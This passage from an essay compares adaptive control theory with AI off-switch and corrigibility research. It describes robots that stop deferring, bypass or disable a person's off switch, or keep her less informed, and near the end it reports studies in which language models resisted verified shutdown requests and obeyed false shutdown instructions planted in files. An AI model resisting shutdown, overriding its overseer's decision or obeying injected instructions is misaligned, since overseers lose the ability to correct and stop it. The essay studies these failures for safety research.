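Safety can also limit which questions a robot asks. Carrying out arbitrary movements on a real arm would be dangerous, but if the robot filters out unsafe movements, people see only acceptable behaviour. Merker and colleagues cite work showing that rewards learned from such data are too favourable to behaviour that people would reject. They avoided the problem by showing the movements in simulation. Even then, the robot could ask only about features on its list of candidates. In the ten-round example, it couldn't ask about the reason for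 the refusals because it couldn't represent that reason.

### A model that fits until the controller changes

Brian Anderson's 2005 paper on the failures of adaptive control includes two plants that show why a good fit may not last:

- 1/(s + 1)
- 1/((s + 1)(0.1s + 1))

Suppose two plants are identical except that the second has an extra lag of a tenth of a second. If an engineer applies a constant input of 1 to each, both outputs rise smoothly to 1 and never differ by more than 0.08. With a little measurement noise, the first plant would look like a good model of the second.

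Suppose the engineer uses that model to design a much faster controller, which multiplies the difference between the command and the output by a gain of 100. According to the model, the output approaches its final value about 100 times as fast as before and never overshoots. The real output overshoots by 58% and oscillates about five times a second before settling. One more lag of a hundredth of a second would make the loop unstable at any gain above about 122. The model was adequate for the slow experiment, but the new controller depends on fast behaviour that the experiment hardly revealed.

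The trial period that Milli and colleagues propose has a similar weakness. Their robot obeys its first ten orders and checks, for each one, whether a maximum-likelihood robot that had seen only that order would have followed it. Such a robot follows any single order that would be the best choice under some set of weights. If the maximum-likelihood robot would have disobeyed too often, the real robot concludes that its model is missing features and obeys every order from then on. In simulations, robots whose models were missing features did better with this test than without it, and robots with complete models did just as well as before. Milli and colleagues know of no equally simple property to test for a robot that acts on its posterior mean.

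The test detects a missing feature only if at least one order, taken by itself, can't be explained by the robot's model. Suppose the robot can take ten actions. If it knows only one feature, only the actions with the highest and lowest scores on that feature can ever be best, so an order for any of the other eight reveals a problem. But if it knows nine of the ten features, then for almost any set of scores, each action is best under some choice of weights, so the robot passes every time and never learns that the tenth feature is missing. The robot in the ten-round example would also pass, because "always good" explains each approval and "always bad" explains each refusal, and the problem appears only when the robot considers all ten answers together.

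Considering all the answers together wouldn't help the robot in Carey's objection, whose software confuses a good action with a bad one. It would pass a trial of any length, because the confusion matters only once the robot makes its own choices. As with Anderson's plants, the failure occurs under a different policy from the one used in the test.

A designer could instead let the robot make its own choices during the trial while someone watches. The first bad action would then expose the error, if the observer noticed it and the harm was small enough to accept.

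### Testing controllers instead of models

In multiple-model control, engineers run several models of the plant side by side and use the controller designed for whichever model currently predicts best. This lets them switch controllers quickly when the plant changes. But like a posterior, the method selects the best of the available models even when all of them are poor.

Unfalsified control tests the controllers themselves against measured data, without a model of the plant. A controller can even be tested before anyone uses it. For the motor, the controllers have the form u = hr − Ky, so an engineer can calculate the command that would have produced the recorded voltage and speed if a given controller had been running:

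r = (u + Ky)/h

If the recorded speed is a poor response to that command, the engineer rejects the controller.

This test also needs varied data. Suppose the motor runs steadily at a speed of 2 with a voltage of 1. For the controller with K = 20 and h = 20.5, the calculated command is (1 + 40)/20.5 = 2, which matches the recorded speed. The controller therefore passes, even though the true motor becomes unstable once K exceeds about 17. The test would reject it only with data from using that controller or from a more varied experiment.

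In a related method, the engineer judges each controller by what happens while it runs. Rosa, Shamma and colleagues, in *Stability Overlay for Adaptive Control Laws Applied to Linear Time-Invariant Systems*, let an ordinary adaptive law propose controllers and add a supervisor that can disqualify them. After a controller has run for a set time, the supervisor checks whether

new size ≤ γ × old size + L

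Here "size" measures the largest inputs and outputs so far, with less weight on older ones. The number γ is between 0 and 1, and L allows for disturbances. The supervisor removes any controller that fails. If every controller fails, the supervisor readmits them all, raises L and lets each one run longer.

They tested this on the motor of Rohrs and colleagues, with the constant command and the disturbance that had caused slow drift. The adaptive law still made the loop unstable at first, but after two switches the supervisor had found a controller that kept it stable. Fixed limits on the settings could also have kept the loop stable, but the engineer would have had to choose them, whereas the supervisor found suitable limits from the data.

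The proof requires that at least one available controller stabilises the plant, that the disturbances are bounded and that the measurements reveal the plant's full state, but the engineer doesn't need to know the plant or the size of the disturbances. Rosa and colleagues also warn that the output may become unacceptably large before the supervisor finds a good controller. Short trials may disqualify good controllers, while long trials give a bad controller more time to do damage.

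A robot could apply the same rule to its permission to act without asking, and lose that permission after bad results. It could always return to an acceptable policy, which is to ask every time. In the ten-round example, the first bad result would come after about three unsupervised actions on average and would cause a loss of 100. The rule would limit the damage even though the robot's model was still wrong, but only if someone noticed the bad result and the robot could not dismiss the report as another human error.

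## Whether lessons from controllers carry over to people and AI systems

The rule that a robot should lose permission to act alone after a bad result comes from a supervisor built for motors. Applying it to robots makes sense only if robots are like motors in the ways that make the rule work.

### The case for borrowing

Perrier (2025) argues in *Out of Control* that control theory should be central to AI alignment. Much of the evidence that AI systems are safe comes from tests of particular models, and the results are hard to generalise. Control theory can offer proofs that cover a range of conditions, and robust control is designed to cope with dynamics missing from the controller's model. Perrier divides an AI system into ten layers, from the hardware to the society around it, and proposes controllers for each layer with guarantees that the next layer up can rely on.

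Feedback lets cruise control hold a car's speed on hills that its designers never described. Similarly, an AI system's values might not have to be exactly right at the start if people could keep finding and correcting the errors. But a robot in the off-switch game may stop asking once it is confident enough about what its owner wants, whereas a cruise controller keeps reading the speed sensor however accurate its model is.

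Some supporters of control theory expect only part of it to carry over to AI. According to *A New Perspective On AI Safety Through Control Theory Methodologies* (2025), the safety methods of online learning, the part of AI closest to feedback control, can't be applied to AI in general. Methods that restrict an AI system, or replace it with a conventional one when it crosses a safety threshold, apply more widely but limit what the AI can do. If the paper is right, overrides should carry over better than methods for repairing a learner.

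### Three papers that cite no adaptive control

The reference lists of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, Milli and colleagues, and Carey have 40 entries in total, none about adaptive control. The researchers may have known about the earlier dispute over stability proofs, but their papers don't draw on it.

The gap probably did not weaken the off-switch theorem, because the theorem concerns a single decision by a robot with a correct prior. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also named wrong models as a subject for future work, and the other two papers addressed it the next year. Fields can also find the same remedies independently. Gaudio and colleagues compare the dead zone to early stopping in machine learning, which ends training once errors on a separate set of data start to rise. They also compare parameter projection to a method that moves any estimate outside a permitted region back to the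 nearest point inside it.

However, adaptive control suggests a possible warning about Milli and colleagues' advice to give a robot too many features rather than too few. As Åström pointed out about the motor, a controller can't learn two settings from data that contain enough information for only one. Milli and colleagues drew new random features for every action in every round, so their simulated robots always had varied data, which a robot in a real kitchen may not get.

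Suppose that every rich dish a robot can cook is also salty. Its owner values richness at 3 and saltiness at −1, so these dishes are worth 2 to her. Her orders would fit a value of 1 for each feature equally well. A robot that settles on those values will later choose a dish that is salty but not rich over a plain one, although she would prefer the plain one. The extra feature helps only if the robot sees dishes where richness and saltiness vary separately.

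The dispute might also have suggested testing how small a model error is enough to end deference. Rohrs and colleagues showed that a small, ordinary omission from a model could defeat a stability proof. Carey's example proves that deference can fail, but it reverses the sign of a large term in the reward function, so it doesn't show whether a smaller error would be enough.

### A loop and a single decision

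In an unstable motor, an oscillation grows each time it goes around the feedback loop. In the off-switch game, a robot with a wrong prior makes a bad choice, but the error can't grow this way because the game has only one decision.

Like real robots, the robot in Milli and colleagues' game makes many decisions. But in their simplified version, neither the next situation nor the person's next order depends on what the robot has just done. Its beliefs can drift in the wrong direction, as the motor's feedback gain did, but it sees the same orders whether or not it obeys them.

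A feedback loop forms if the robot learns only by asking. In the ten-round example, the robot became overconfident and stopped asking, so it heard no more refusals. This loop preserves the error without amplifying it. The robot loses 23 per decision on average, or 460 over 20 decisions. In the heater example, a deviation of 0.1 degrees would grow past 300 degrees within 20 minutes if the controller's estimates stayed the same. The heater's failure is more violent, but it is obvious and supplies the data that correct the estimates, while the robot's failure may produce no such signal.

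The small-gain theorem is therefore much less useful for deference than for motors, which weakens the case for using robust control to design robots. Normalisation loses much of its purpose for the same reason. Worst-case choice is less affected, because it applies to a single decision as well as a long series of them.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* extends a private-information version of the off-switch game from one step to many. In the longer game, possible future rewards can outweigh the robot's present reason to defer. A limit on gain would not solve this incentive problem, so adding steps to the game doesn't necessarily make it resemble the motor.

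### What each learner can measure

A motor's controller can read the speed from a sensor, but no instrument shows how far a robot is from knowing what its owner wants. Controllers have an error they can't measure too, the parameter error, which Gaudio and colleagues distinguish from the measurable output error. A robot can also measure a kind of output error by counting how often its owner's orders differ from its predictions.

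An engineer usually wants a controller to keep its output error small. If the motor keeps following the reference model, wrong settings may not matter. But a robot can predict its owner's orders perfectly and still harm her, as in Carey's example of a robot that confuses a good action with a bad one.

Perrier's worked example relies on a suitable measurement. The plant is an AI model's weights, and the control input is the update at each training step. The output is a score for performance or safety, such as toxicity, which the controller keeps near a chosen target. The example assumes that the score is a known linear function of the weights, plus noise, which may be a reasonable approximation for small changes in a narrow score. Nobody has a comparable score for everything a person wants. If designers had one, they could train the system on it directly, though the system would also learn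 any flaws in the score.

This difference mainly weakens the case for repairing the model, because dead zones and supervisors like that of Rosa and colleagues work only when the error can be measured. An override doesn't need that measurement when the danger is physical, such as a car approaching a wall. Otherwise, a person has to judge whether something has gone wrong.

A second speed sensor gives an engineer another way to check the first, but more information can affect a robot differently. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that, in their game, the robot learns what the person wants only from her use of the off switch. If it had another source, the robot might disable the switch, consult that source and then decide for itself.

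For example, suppose that in the two-outcome game with p = 0.95 and a person who errs 5% of the time, the robot can also consult a record of her past choices, which it believes is wrong only 1% of the time. Deferring is worth 8.8 and relying on the record is worth 9.4, so the robot bypasses her. But the record also gives the robot another error rate to misjudge, and if the record is really wrong 20% of the time, the robot gets only 6.6.

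### Knowing where the model is weak

Engineers usually trust their models at low frequencies and distrust them at high ones. In the motor example, the small-gain test allowed more than five times as much feedback gain when it used the size of the modelling error at each frequency instead of only its largest value.

Nobody has similarly mapped where models of human values fail. The closest equivalent to frequency may be how much is at stake. In Neth's hotel example, the robot tolerated many more errors if it assumed that people err mostly when the stakes are low. But that assumption comes from a convenient formula, and some errors, such as lies, might be more common when the stakes are high.

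Even a good account of where people make mistakes would not let us do everything an engineer can do with frequency. In a stable linear plant, a slow sine wave eventually produces only a slow response, so an engineer can test slow behaviour separately and filter out fast signals. But a feature missing from a robot's model can matter in any decision. If the robot doesn't know that its owner cares about the distance between a cup and the table, it can't filter out the choices that depend on that distance.

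Without such a map, a designer who wants a robust policy has to allow for a wider set of models. As the earlier examples showed, this can make a robot switch itself off unnecessarily, or act without being asked if it thinks stopping might be disastrous. Repairs based on filtering also become harder, because the designer doesn't know which evidence to remove.

### People who adapt to the machine

A person may change her behaviour in response to the robot, and control engineers have seen this problem in aircraft. Habboush and Yildiz (2022) write in *An Adaptive Pilot Model with Reaction Time-Delay* that several flight tests showed unfavourable interactions between pilots and adaptive controllers, and that such controllers are still uncommon in aircraft with human pilots.

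One analysis models an aircraft's pilot as a second adaptive controller around its automatic one. The inner, automatic controller adjusts its settings to make the aircraft follow a reference model. The pilot, who knows how the aircraft normally behaves but not what has changed, adjusts to the combined system after a reaction delay. The analysis proves that the pilot's tracking error and the errors in the pilot's settings stay bounded if the delay is short enough. *A Control Theoretical Adaptive Human Pilot Model* (2020) reports experiments in which a related model produced system responses similar to those of human operators.

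So engineers can test a human model against real people, at least for a narrow task. But they already know the pilot is trying to make the aircraft follow a command, whereas the robot in the off-switch game doesn't know the person's goal.

People may also become less careful. Suppose a robot has been right so often that its owner now approves half of its proposals without looking, and judges the rest perfectly. She never refuses a good action, so the robot has no reason to stop deferring. If circumstances change and half of its proposed actions are bad, the average result is

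0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 0.5 × 100 = −20

It would be 5 if she checked every proposal. The robot is as deferential as before, but its deference no longer protects her.

An override that relies on a person's attention has the same weakness. Carey and Everitt's vigilance condition requires the robot to keep the person attentive, but the condition is hard to specify and test. Slow adaptation is also less reliable when people adapt, because its guarantee assumes that the signals don't depend on the adaptation. In the two-outcome game, the designer would have to let the person's error rate change with the robot's record.

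### Deference can fail with a correct model

A robot can have a good reason not to defer even when its model is correct and the person is rational. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) show this with a robot that helps someone delete files, in *Will an AI with Private Information Allow Itself to Be Switched Off?*, an early version of their paper on the partially observable off-switch game.

The person knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The robot has some code for deleting the files and knows whether it is legacy code, written for version 1.0, or modern code, written for version 2.0. Neither knows what the other knows. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

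| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

Not running the code is worth 0. If the robot always asks, the person can't tell which code it has, so her best policy is to refuse on version 1.0 and approve on version 2.0. The average payoff is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. They do better if the robot runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. If she keeps the same policy, the average is (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. It rises because the robot now runs legacy code on version 1.0, where she would have refused it.

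The original off-switch game is a special case in which the robot knows nothing relevant that the person doesn't. Garber and colleagues prove that always deferring is one of the best policies in that case, and that never deferring is one of the best if instead the person knows nothing relevant that the robot doesn't.

Between these extremes, the robot may defer less when the person is better informed. In a variant of the example, the computer may run version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0, and the code again comes in two types. The robot does best to ask about both types if the person can see only the first digit of the version number, but to run one type without asking if she can see the whole number. The extra information raises the average payoff from 1 to 1.33.

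Communication can have the same effect. If the robot in the first example could tell the person which code it had, she could make every decision correctly and the average payoff would be 2. But if the robot can send only a few messages, being able to send one more may make it defer less. Garber and colleagues prove that, however many messages the robot starts with, there is a game in which adding one more message changes the robot from always asking to almost never asking. The best possible payoff doesn't fall, because the pair can ignore the extra message.

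These results assume that the person takes into account what the robot's decision to ask reveals. Garber and colleagues also consider a person who ignores this, and find that giving her more information can still make the robot defer less. The extra information can even lower the payoff, so the robot could have a reason to keep her less informed.

The Rohrs counterexamples have no equivalent of this failure, because the motor's controller was provably stable when its model was right. Here the model is already right, so repairing it doesn't help. A designer could force the robot to ask every time, but in the first example this would lower the payoff by 0.75 per decision. That loss might be acceptable if the payoffs leave out something the person cares about, which Garber and colleagues consider a real possibility. Their game lasts one round and asking itself carries no penalty, and they leave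 open how often such situations arise in practice.

### Evidence from present AI systems

The off-switch models describe present AI systems only loosely. Language models learn to accept correction through training, and they have no explicit prior, which a designer could inspect, over what a person wants. A designer therefore can't simply correct β, cap p or choose an uncertainty set, which makes both repair and worst-case choice harder to apply. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) points out that the off-switch result requires an agent that already tries to maximise a person's utility, and building one is a difficult open problem. According to *The Veto Variable*, it is also unknown whether the most advanced trained systems represent shutdown as a cost. The off-switch models show how a certain kind of reasoner could stop deferring, but they don't predict how often a language model will.

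*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence from tests of seven AI models. It inserted shutdown requests into recorded sessions of computer work and gave the models a way to verify who had sent each request. The models failed to comply in about 1% to 4% of tests, depending on the type of work, though one model failed in nearly 12% of tests on one type. No model complied every time, and some continued even after confirming that the request was genuine.

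Every model complied less often on at least one of the two sets of tasks that the researchers repeated without a way to verify requests. The researchers also hid false shutdown requests in files that the models read while working. Several of the models that most readily obeyed genuine requests often obeyed the false ones too. This is a practical version of Neth's problem of misleading signals. The models had no signature check in the runs with false requests, so the results don't show whether one would have stopped them from obeying.

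When the models gave reasons for not stopping, common ones were that the request might not be genuine, that the task took priority, or that the work was nearly complete. The first resembles a robot's reason for ignoring an order that it classifies as human error. But Biyani and colleagues caution that stated reasons don't establish what caused the behaviour.

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) doubts that such tests show a serious danger. In an earlier experiment by Schlatter and colleagues, the three most capable of 13 models avoided shutdown in about nine out of ten runs. Telling them to allow shutdown reduced the rate to 2% or less in two of the three, and a more forceful instruction did the same for the third. In a follow-up, researchers at Google DeepMind found that explaining how to comply eliminated the resistance in the three models they tested. Thorstad adds that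 the experiment used a single task in which continuing would have done no significant harm.

The effect of clearer instructions suggests that much of the resistance came from misunderstanding, which favours repair. The models that continued after verifying a request are better evidence for an override. In the tests of Biyani and colleagues, the model chose whether to stop, but a separate program could have ended the process regardless of what the model chose.
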